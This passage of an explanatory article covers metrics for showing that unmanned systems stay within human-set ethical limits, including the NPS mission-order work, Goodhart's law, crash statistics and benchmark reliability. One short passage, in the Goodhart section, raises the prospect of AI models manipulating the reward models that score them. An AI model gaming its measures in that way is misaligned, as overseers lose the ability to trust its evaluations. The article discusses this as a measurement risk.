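# Meaningful metrics for the ethical supervision of unmanned systems

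## What ethical supervision of an unmanned system means, and the problem of measuring it

An unmanned system is a land, sea or air vehicle or robot that has no person aboard and carries out at least part of its task without moment-to-moment steering. Navies and rescue services use them for jobs that are too remote, too dangerous or too dull for a crew. The people who send these machines remain answerable for what they do, so they need evidence before launch that a machine will stay within the legal and ethical limits they have set. Measurements can supply part of that evidence, but it is still an open question which measurements to use and how far a commander can rely on them.

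*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report from the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, includes a test mission in which a drone has to find a drifting lifeboat with several people in it, follow it, relay communications and serve as a beacon. Suppose the drone loses radio contact an hour after launch. Its commander has ordered it to stay with the boat, to keep out of a neighbouring country's airspace and to turn for home when its fuel reaches a certain reserve. Five hours later the current has carried the lifeboat to the edge of that airspace. If the orders rank the border above the boat, the drone should circle on its own side while the survivors drift away. If the orders do not cover the case, the outcome depends on what the programmers built in. The commander cannot intervene without radio contact, so she has to find out before launch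 how the drone will behave.

### Who answers for the machine

Ethical supervision is human direction of an unmanned system in which named people set its goals and limits and stay responsible for what it does. The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, describes the aim as a commander's confidence that the machines "will do what they are told to do" and will not do what their orders forbid. The second part is much harder to show. Testers can find out whether a drone can find a lifeboat by putting one in the water. But to show that it will never enter forbidden airspace, they have to think of the circumstances in which it might, and a hundred flights without incident are little evidence about a circumstance that none of them included.

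"Ethical" has a fairly narrow sense here. The NPS group wants to hold robots to the same kind of constraints that armed forces already place on people. Sailors and soldiers do morally difficult work by formally qualifying for it and by following orders that comply with the law of armed conflict and with their rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may use force. Under this approach, a robot has to carry out orders that contain the ethical limits and that a legally culpable person wrote and understood, but it does not have to reason about right and wrong itself.

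It is practical to try this at sea first. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a web page with the same title as the 2020 report, points out that telling friend, foe and neutral apart is much simpler on the ocean than on land. But it can still be difficult. In the hardest of the report's scenarios, an adversary arranges for a hospital ship to give off the electronic signals of a warship, and a machine that reacts at once attacks it, which is a war crime.

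### From steering to orders in advance

A person can supervise a machine by steering it, using a live picture and a control stick to make every decision. This requires an unbroken connection with very little delay, which is often impossible under water. Seawater absorbs radio, so operators have to send commands as sound, which travels at roughly 1.5 kilometres per second. A correction takes ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the operator who sends it is reacting to a report that is already ten seconds old.

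The supervisor can leave steering and other routine work to the machine but approve each important step, such as an approach to another vessel or the firing of a weapon. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". The connection to the machine can be slow and can drop out between decisions, but it has to work when a decision is due, and the supervisor has to see enough to judge.

With a human "on the loop", the machine acts on its own while a supervisor watches and can stop it. One person can then supervise several machines, but this demands attention, because the power to stop a machine is useful only if the supervisor notices the problem and the order arrives in time. A failed link is also a problem, because the machine receives no signal whether the supervisor is content or is urgently ordering it to stop.

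The remaining option is to set the orders in advance. The commander writes down goals and limits before launch, and the machine follows them on its own, without needing a communications link. But all human judgement then happens at the start, when the commander knows least about what the machine will meet.

The Naval Postgraduate School notes that distance, long periods on station and a harsh physical environment all limit an operator's control. An opponent can limit it further by jamming the link or feeding it false information. These pressures make supervision that depends on a connection less reliable and push commanders towards advance orders. Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can still keep control at long range, even in what they call denied, degraded and deceptive environments, provided the orders are well defined and the messages secure. They base this on writing orders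 for four naval scenarios, checking them for logical coherence and developing them for simulation. This work is much weaker evidence of how a vehicle will behave after three weeks in bad weather than of what orders can express.

Forms of supervision can also be combined. For its most demanding class of mission, the 2020 report calls for a human to confirm the machine's identification of a target and to authorise any lethal force. An order written in advance can therefore include a point at which the machine must stop and request human approval. If the link is down at that point and the order gives no alternative, the machine may not fire. Many people would want that result if the target might be a hospital ship, but they might feel differently if the machine were guarding a ship that was actually under attack. Whoever writes the order has to choose between risking an attack on a hospital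 ship and risking a failure to defend a ship under attack, without knowing which situation will arise.

### Metrics, constructs and proxies

A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a number or a category. The quality one wants to know about, called the construct, usually cannot be observed directly, so people measure a proxy, which is something easier to observe. For example, a car insurer may want to know how careful a driver is. Care is the construct, speeding fines are the proxy, and the metric is the number of fines in the past three years. That number is exact but an unreliable measure of care, because someone who hardly drives or who knows where the cameras are can have as few fines as a careful driver.

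The driver who slows down only for cameras illustrates a problem that *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces to the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that people who know how others assess them start working towards the metric and lose sight of what it was supposed to track. The driver who hardly drives is the more troublesome case for unmanned systems, because the number can mislead even when nobody games it. Suppose the commander wants to measure restraint and counts how many times the drone entered forbidden airspace in trials. A score of zero may reflect restraint, or it may mean that the lifeboat never drifted near the border during those trials.

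Unlike the insurer, anyone evaluating supervision has two parties to assess. *A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* warns that the vehicle's performance does not necessarily imply anything about the operator's, or vice versa. A capable machine can perform well throughout a series of trials despite an inattentive supervisor, and an alert supervisor can correct a poor machine so smoothly that the mission log looks excellent. The taxonomy therefore calls for measures of the combined human and machine system as well as of each part.

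### The 2021 position paper

Two members of the NPS group, Brutzman and Blais (2021), raised this problem with other researchers in *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems*, a two-page paper dated 30 November 2021. They complain that applied AI tends to begin from "Here are the measurements we know how to take" and then over-extrapolate from those measurements to whatever conclusion is of interest. An editorial note describes the paper as an outline of intended discussion topics, and it contains no experiment, so its value lies in how it frames the problem.

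Brutzman and Blais call precise measurement necessary and appealing, but they worry that a precise measurement may not apply broadly. Engineers can state the lifeboat drone's navigation error to within a few metres, for example, because the equipment to measure it exists. That figure shows that the drone can respect the border if its orders and software lead it to, but people may cite it as evidence that the drone will.

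The paper replaces the bad habit with three questions. How do we define meaningful objectives and outcomes for a particular unmanned system? How do we measure the characteristics that indicate expected success or failure? And how do we then assemble exemplars, meaning standard example missions, into test suites that keep confirming success over the system's whole life? The order matters because it means deciding what counts as success before choosing how to measure it. The word "expected" also matters, because a commander about to launch needs a prediction, and a record of past missions helps her only if something connects those missions to the next one.

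Brutzman and Blais make five assertions. First, metrics are essential, and too many AI systems have ill-defined ones that do not match their builders' ambitious goals. Second, precision is necessary, and every claim is suspect unless it rests on a clear answer to the question "How do you measure that?" Third, general metrics are elusive, and a metric that does not help anyone evaluate an objective is confusing and counterproductive. Fourth, humans own ethical responsibility and authority, and cannot fully delegate them to a machine under the ill-defined heading of "autonomy". The fifth assertion concerns whether we can tell if a system is getting better or worse. The paper suggests a repeatable test suite, run again as the software, the human supervisors and the mission goals change, which "might" confirm what the system can still do and where it falls short.

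Precision and generality, both on this list, are in tension, and the paper does not resolve it. Measurements are precise largely because they are taken under fixed conditions, but a general claim must also cover conditions that nobody has fixed. The only solution the paper hints at is to assess particular systems on particular missions instead of looking for one number that sums up ethical behaviour. This is sensible, but the commander must still judge how closely her mission resembles the ones in the test suite.

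Brutzman and Blais are more confident about the orders themselves. They say that the goals, constraints and metrics that humans and robots share can be formally verified as consistent and tested in repeatable ways. The NPS method does this by writing mission orders in a vocabulary that software can check. Such a check is useful because it could in principle show the commander that "stay with the boat" and "stay out of that airspace" may conflict, but it cannot establish whether the drone will obey.

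The paper also explicitly leaves ethical judgement to people acting under shared laws and governance, stating, "We are not interested in deciding whether specific activities are ethical or not." This makes measurement much easier, because a position log can show whether the drone crossed the line, but not whether it should have crossed it to save six people. A perfect score therefore shows that the machine followed its orders faithfully, not that the orders were good. A machine that flawlessly carried out an unlawful order would do well on such a test, and only the humans above it could object. The word "fully" in the assertion about delegation also implies that people may delegate some authority, but the paper gives no measure of how much.

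### The symposium and the book

Brutzman and Blais wrote their paper for a spring symposium on metrics for AI's proficiency in ethical reasoning, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held on 21–23 March 2022. The call for papers, AAAI's *Approaches to Ethical Computing*, suggested that an AI could come to evaluate its own decisions and improve its ethical reasoning, much as a child does while growing up. It also expressed doubt that ordinary software tests would work for such a machine, because what counts as ethical often depends on judgements made within a situation. Brutzman and Blais instead keep the judgement with people and test the rest, which avoids much of that problem. Some of it remains, though, when a commander has to define "hostile vessel" in terms that a machine can check against its sensor data.

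Brutzman and Blais would not assign ethical value to a machine's actions based on their outcomes, but another talk at the symposium that morning proposed doing so. Whether anyone can score ethics this way is still disputed. According to the AAAI programme, the first day opened with an ice breaker on the most egregious marketing claim of "ethical AI", so the participants were aware of over-extrapolation. Brutzman and Blais gave the last of the twelve presentations, in a session meant to find common themes.

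Much of this early work is connected to Raytheon, an arms manufacturer. Raytheon funded the 2020 NPS report and employed five of the seven organisers listed in the call. The book that followed, *Trolley Crash* (Wu, Salpukas and colleagues, 2024), has four editors, all from Raytheon or its parent company, RTX. A company that sells unmanned weapons has an interest in how the question of whether people can supervise them ethically is answered, though that is not an argument against anything in the book.

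Brutzman and Blais wrote Chapter 11 of *Trolley Crash*, "Designing Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Autonomous Systems". Its title adds "Designing" to the 2021 paper's title and replaces "unmanned" with "autonomous". "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, which anyone can verify by looking, but "autonomous" concerns who makes the decisions, and the 2021 paper had put "autonomy" in quotation marks as ill-defined.

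The questions in the 2021 outline are still relevant. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* finds little or no consensus on how to test AI systems that humans oversee, even where a failure of oversight could kill people. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) still had to reconcile many diverging accounts of what human control requires in practice. *REBAR* (2026), which proposes a numerical benchmark for the ethical performance of autonomous systems, describes existing frameworks for ethics in robots and other embodied AI as mostly qualitative.

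## Why precise measurements support less than is claimed from them

Suppose the commander of the lifeboat drone reads in a test report that the drone flew 300 missions and never entered forbidden airspace. A colleague concludes that it will not cross the border. Satellite positioning recorded every flight, so the count may be exactly right, but the conclusion also depends on four other conditions. Border entries must be a fair measure of restraint, the test missions must resemble the one she is about to order, there must be enough of them to expose a rare failure, and the builders must not have tuned the drone to the test. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and more precise positioning would not fix any of them.

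Most of the evidence on how such conclusions go wrong comes from driverless cars and AI benchmarks, which have a much larger public record than naval drones.

### When the proxy differs from the construct

For years, the usual measure of a self-driving car under test was its number of disengagements, the times when the test driver took over or the software handed back control. California required companies to report these events every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. The count is easy to collect and seems to show how often a car nearly got into trouble.

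A disengagement count gives equal weight to every takeover, whatever the reason for it. A driver might brake because the software has missed a cyclist, or take the wheel to get around a delivery van that is blocking the lane. Some takeovers expose a situation that engineers had not planned for, while others repeat a bug that is already being fixed. A company can improve its figure by testing on wide suburban roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous. The count also omits mistakes that the driver does not notice, and it cannot be used for driverless cars, which have no driver to take over.

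The number of times the supervisor of an unmanned vessel intervenes is just as ambiguous. If she rarely steps in, the vessel may need little correction, or she may have stopped watching. How often she approves the machine's proposals is no better a measure of control.

A crash count depends on which collisions somebody decides to include, even though each collision is a physical event. This problem arose when *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. US rules at the time required companies to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, left more than half of American crashes in 2019 unreported to the police, according to one estimate the paper cites.

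To make the two comparable, the researchers read the written account of every incident that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because a human was driving, the car was off the public road or there was no real crash. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough to report to the police.

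The decision about which crashes to count reverses the result. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, covered about 50 million miles with no human driver in the period studied, and its cars had 372 crashes of any size, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so on this comparison the driverless cars look almost twice as dangerous. But Teoh and colleagues judged only 64 of the 372 crashes serious enough to report. Counting only those crashes over the same miles gives 1.28 per million, 68% below the human rate.

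### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a drone fails on a fraction p of its missions, and that each mission is independent of the others. It gets through one mission without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n missions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher failure rate makes a clean series less likely. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, a tester looks for the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

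(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a drone completes 300 missions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A drone with a 1% failure rate would still complete 300 missions without a failure about one time in twenty. The commander can therefore rule out a failure rate well above 1%, but not one slightly below it. If she sends a drone with a 1% failure rate on a hundred missions, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

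The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but she would need 30,000 clean missions to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. After a single failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so she would need about 470 missions to get back to 1 in 100.

This assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the missions to come. Three hundred simulator runs with the same wind, current and software may amount to one run repeated 300 times. If the engineers changed the software after the two hundredth flight, only the last hundred flights are evidence about the drone she is about to launch, unless she has reason to think the change made no difference.

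Ten years ago, the same sort of arithmetic caused trouble for the makers of driverless cars. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far test cars would have to drive to show statistically that they were reliable. For deaths and injuries, the distance was hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release. Waymo has since passed the lower end of that range, but largely by running a public taxi service, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

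The rarer a harm is, the more miles it takes to measure its rate. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but cars as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still be nearly three times the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

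The same 50 million miles are enough to compare Waymo with human drivers on all crashes combined. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes than human drivers, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three and a half times as high. The data therefore don't show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are.

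*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reports a fair objection to treating a vehicle as if people knew only its mileage. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, which give some confidence before it drives. On this view, testers should ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Suppose that engineering analysis has left the commander 90% sure that her drone fails only once in 10,000 missions, with a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it fail once in 100. After 300 clean missions, Bayes' rule reduces the chance of the hidden fault from 10% to about 0.6%, which is much more useful to know than the upper bound alone. But if she had started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the chance would still be about 5%. And if the hidden fault causes a failure only once in 1,000 missions, the same 300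 flights reduce an even chance only to 43%. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that much depends on the confidence people start with, so the commander has to examine the basis for her 90%.

### When the conditions of use differ from the test

In 2016 members of the same mailing list discussed Kalra and Paddock's figures. One of them had read off a graph that a million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than other cars. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) added that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human fleet. Frequency is easy to overlook, but a test that includes every kind of mission can still mislead if it includes them in the wrong proportions.

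A drone might fail on 0.1% of easy missions and 20% of hard ones, such as those that combine strong wind, a failed radio link and a lifeboat drifting towards a border. If 5% of the test missions are hard, its failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. If half the missions are hard once the drone enters service, because crews call for help mostly in bad weather, the same drone's failure rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%.

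More testing of the same kind does not help. Another ten thousand flights with 5% hard missions would narrow the error bars around the 1.1%, moving them further from the 10% that the commander will get.

The mix can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival drone fails on 2% of missions whether they are easy or hard:

| | Easy missions | Hard missions | Test (5% hard) | Service (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
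| Drone A | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Drone B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A navy that buys on the overall test score chooses drone A, which will fail about five times as often in service.

Testers should report results for easy and hard missions separately, so that each buyer can weight them for the work they plan to do. Doing so often shows how little the testers know about hard missions. If 5% of a series of 300 missions are hard, that is only 15 missions. If three of those fail, the estimated failure rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 48%. The buyer also has to know how common hard missions will be, which is partly guesswork for a new kind of operation. Weighting also can't correct for a condition that the testers left out entirely.

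### Goodhart's law

When money or approval depends on a number, people try to improve it, and the link between the number and the quality it is meant to measure can weaken or break, as when drivers slow down only for cameras. Researchers call this Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguished four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each type needs different precautions.

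Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever somebody picks the highest score on a proxy that tracks the goal imperfectly, even if nobody behaves badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, if a navy tests twenty drones and buys the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

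*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the real quality and ξ is the error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected quality of a drone with score M is

M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any lead is luck, and a drone that scores ten points above the average is probably about five points better. The buyer can allow for this by discounting the winning score, and still gets a better drone than by choosing at random.

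The result is much worse when the error occasionally takes enormous values. *On Goodhart's law* shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. The candidates at the very top then got there because of huge errors, so choosing the highest gives a worse result than choosing one slightly lower. Testers can partly guard against this by checking for freak results, such as a simulator bug that awards thousands of points, before they look at the ranking.

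In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works well over the ordinary range and fails beyond it. Among ordinary drones, fewer border entries may well correlate with better navigation. But a manufacturer determined to reach zero entries can program its drone to turn back thirty kilometres from the border, and so abandon the lifeboat. *Embedded Agency* relates this to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of one's data) and extrapolation (estimating outside it). This failure is harder to anticipate than the luck in a winning score, because behaviour changes sharply at a point nobody has observed yet.

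Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the training of language models, where developers use a "reward model" to stand in for human judges. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model can learn to favour length, and training a language model to score well on it then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, well-trained crews may send frequent status messages and have few incidents, but a supervisor who orders a badly trained crew to send more messages will not make it any safer.

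In adversarial Goodhart, somebody or something manipulates the proxy. A manufacturer that learns the test scenarios in advance can program its drone to recognise them. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover manipulation by the AI model itself, because the models of 2022 were too weak to attempt it. The paper warned that its findings might no longer hold once models could.

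A similar result can happen without any intention to cheat. *On Goodhart's law* counts overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. Overfitting happens when a learning system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. If engineers adjust a drone after every failed test and rerun the same tests, they are fitting it to those tests.

### Fewer injury crashes and a freeway ban

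In September 2026 Waymo reported that its driverless cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, more than 270 million miles to the end of June. It put the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", a judgment that appears to contradict Waymo's figures.

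Six days before the order, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the following day another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but the department was concerned that they kept happening. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and that Waymo had made changes that were supposed to prevent more.

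Both facts can be true because the 82% comes from a count of injury crashes. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to that count, so the four cars in November would not have changed the figure. Like the lifeboat drone's forbidden airspace, the closed lane was a limit somebody had set, and the cars crossed it. A metric for obeying limits has to count crossings, whether or not anyone was hurt.

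The roads also differ, because Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark for surface streets. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and after the incidents in May it suspended freeway rides nationwide until late July. A record that ends in June therefore contains little evidence of how the cars handle freeway construction.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that ten of the 1,026 injury crashes expected of human drivers would have happened in work zones, and that Waymo's cars had thirty more crashes there than they actually did. They would be at least three times as dangerous as human drivers in work zones, yet the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. This example is invented, and nothing in the published record shows that Waymo's cars injure more workers than human drivers do, but the 82% reduction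 does not rule it out.

The department's evidence is also incomplete. It covers four cars, while Waymo provides half a million rides each week, and human drivers enter work zones too. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or compare it with the rate for human drivers. The incidents do support the narrower conclusion that the changes made after May did not solve the problem. It is therefore reasonable to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo shows that further changes have solved it.

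Waymo's cars in November also differed somewhat from those that had driven most of the 270 million miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. He adds that remote staff can help a car in difficulty. The crash record therefore measures cars and people together, and is not evidence of what the software would do alone.

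Independent analysis broadly supports Waymo's safety claims for surface streets. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, very close to the company's figure, although their data end in December 2024 and cover less than a fifth of the distance in the company's data. They also found that Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from only two crashes.

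The study is not wholly independent, because it relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. No other company in the field releases enough mileage data for a comparison. Part of the reduction in injuries also comes from cars being empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the car had occupants. The researchers note that having fewer people in the cars could still benefit the public, unless robotaxis add to the traffic.

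Teoh and colleagues also write that a lower crash rate than humans have does not make a driverless service "safe". Their human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing the cars with that benchmark helps show whether a city would have fewer crashes if they replaced average drivers, but a regulator might prefer to compare them with a sober, attentive driver. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is about as much as the data support.

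### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers of AI models compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The usual headline figure is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) set out to find how unreliable a model can be without this figure showing it. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants that test the same skill, and put every question to each of 18 models six times.

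The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model got a whole family right, which required sixteen correct answers, four for each of the four variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%. The drop was much larger further down the ranking, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 91% to 63%.

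Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some drop is expected, because small error rates compound. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

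Assuming that trials are independent can hide a consistent failure. If a machine always fails in one situation, repeating a different situation a hundred times won't reveal it. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a family of four question variants, it most often made them on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, while all the models together gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three. A tester who had happened to pick one of those three would have thought the skill was sound.

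People also tend to assume that a machine that can do difficult tasks can also do easy ones. Kelly and colleagues compared which categories people and models find hard and reported a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest categories. A supervisor's sense of what is easy is therefore a poor guide to where these models will fail. For example, if a drone used such a model to interpret its camera images, good route planning would not be evidence that it could count the people in a lifeboat.

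Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the 86% should not be treated as the reliability of AI models on easy tasks in general. The questions are also somewhat harder than the title suggests. Human raters, who had one attempt each, got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try. The benchmark is good evidence that models with high single-try accuracy can still fail persistently, but weaker evidence of how often a user will encounter such failures.

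Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its designers have in mind. It depends on details that a headline score leaves out. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, count a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score for whole families from 67% to 63%. This rule makes sense for a question about coffee mugs, but an armed drone that declines to act on an ambiguous target may be doing what its commander wants. A benchmark of ethical behaviour, such as the one in the REBAR drone experiment, has to specify which refusals are failures before its scores can be interpreted.

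### When a proxy is good enough

Measuring is still worthwhile despite these limits. Nobody can observe restraint directly, so a commander who rejects every proxy has to rely on her impressions, perhaps of one memorable demonstration or of an engineer who seemed trustworthy. Those impressions are also proxies, and nobody has checked them. Brutzman and Blais call precise metrics necessary and object only to claiming more from them than they support.

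A proxy is justified when somebody has tested its link to the construct and stated the range within which the link holds. The IIHS study does both reasonably well. It uses a subjective proxy, a judgement of whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and compares it with signs in the reports that the police had been involved. Such signs appeared in 16% of the crashes judged too minor to report, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those judged reportable. The match is imperfect, but the percentages rise in the expected order, and earlier studies using other methods also found lower crash rates for these cars. The study limits its conclusion to the cars and places it covered, and warns that the conclusion may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo has yet to enter.

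The lifeboat drone's testers could do something similar with border entries. They could release the boat where the current will carry it to the border, so that an unrestrained drone would have every opportunity to cross. They could install software with a deliberately faulty border rule and confirm that the count goes up. Experienced officers could watch recordings of some flights, without knowing the scores, and judge whether the drone held back when it should have and stayed with the boat as long as it could. If a drone with no border entries keeps abandoning survivors early, the count is not measuring what the commander cares about, and the testers need to add a second measure.

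Testers would also have to record the limits of their tests, such as currents of up to two knots, radio silence of up to six hours and one version of the software. Even within those limits, the link between border entries and what they are meant to measure can weaken once manufacturers know that border entries decide who wins the contract, which is one reason to keep checking it after the drone enters service. Outside those limits, the commander has no tested link to rely on. If a four-knot current is forecast for tomorrow, the 300 clean flights do not cover her mission, and she can order new trials, keep the drone within radio range or send a crew.

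## Defining success and failure in the mission order

Testers can count a border crossing as a failure only after someone has defined it as one. Brutzman, Blais and their NPS colleagues put such definitions in the mission order itself. The order divides the mission into phases, such as launching or searching, and each phase into one or more goals. Every goal must end in a result the machine can report, and the order states the next step for each result.

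Software can check an order in this form before launch, and in their 2020 report Brutzman and colleagues base the commander's confidence in the machine on that check. Their first design was quite different, and its weaknesses explain why the orders now take this form.

### From Phoenix to Aries

Phoenix, an unmanned submarine about six feet long, first went to sea in the mid-1990s. The group modelled Phoenix's software on the crew of a submarine. The lowest level moved the rudders and ran the thrusters, as junior sailors do. The middle level carried out tasks such as searching an area, as the officers on watch do. The top level chose the next task, as the captain does.

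At the time, the group assumed that only artificial intelligence could replace a captain. They wrote the top level in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from rules and facts, and ran it on a separate computer inside the vehicle. To start a mission, the software searched for a proof that the vehicle could carry it out under the given rules. If it found none, the mission ended.

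Phoenix did well at sea, but the group could not prove in general that a mission would run as intended. Its rules used predicate logic, which allows statements about everything of a certain kind, such as "every search area has a safe exit". No procedure can settle every question posed in this logic. A contradiction hidden among the rules could also make the vehicle unpredictable, because in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) report that they later stopped using Prolog to check missions as well, because they considered it potentially undecidable, meaning that a check might never reach an answer.

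For Aries, a larger vehicle that replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s, the group used a finite-state machine, which is a fixed list of states with a table that gives the next state for each possible result. The top level now looked up the next task instead of deriving it. A tester could follow every entry in the table from launch to recovery, and Brutzman and colleagues write that this is how they proved that the Aries missions did what the programmers intended.

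The proof covered only the top level. A vehicle searching an unmapped area has to record where it has been and back out of dead ends, and nobody can test such a search on every possible seabed. The group therefore treats any lower-level problem as a failure of the goal, and adds a time limit after which a task counts as failed. The mission order stays short enough to check even if the search relies on machine learning. This approach works only if the vehicle can detect that it has failed.

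### A third outcome

Goals on Aries could end only in success or failure, and neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its software. In the early 2010s the group began to plan for larger robots that could do more harm, and decided that two outcomes were too few. For example, the lifeboat drone may still be searching when it reaches the edge of forbidden airspace. It has not found the boat, but the search has not really failed, since the boat may be just ahead. If this counts as a failure under the order, the drone responds as it would to an engine fault. A third outcome lets the commander choose a different response, such as having the drone circle at the border and report its position. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues presented this three-outcome logic in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018).

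The group uses the term "constraints" for the limits behind the third outcome. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) gives no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples. A constraint applies while the machine pursues a goal, and the mission's author can attach it to one goal or to the whole mission. In one of the group's example missions, an underwater vehicle has to stay 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects. Another constraint requires it to be able to detect vessels up to 5,000 metres away, so if its sensors deteriorate, the current goal ends before the vehicle comes close to an undetected ship.

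The vehicle reports a failure only when it cannot recover. For example, if an engine does not start at the first attempt, the goal remains in progress.

Mathematically, the order is a function. If G is the set of goals, E the set of end states and R the set {success, failure, exception}, then

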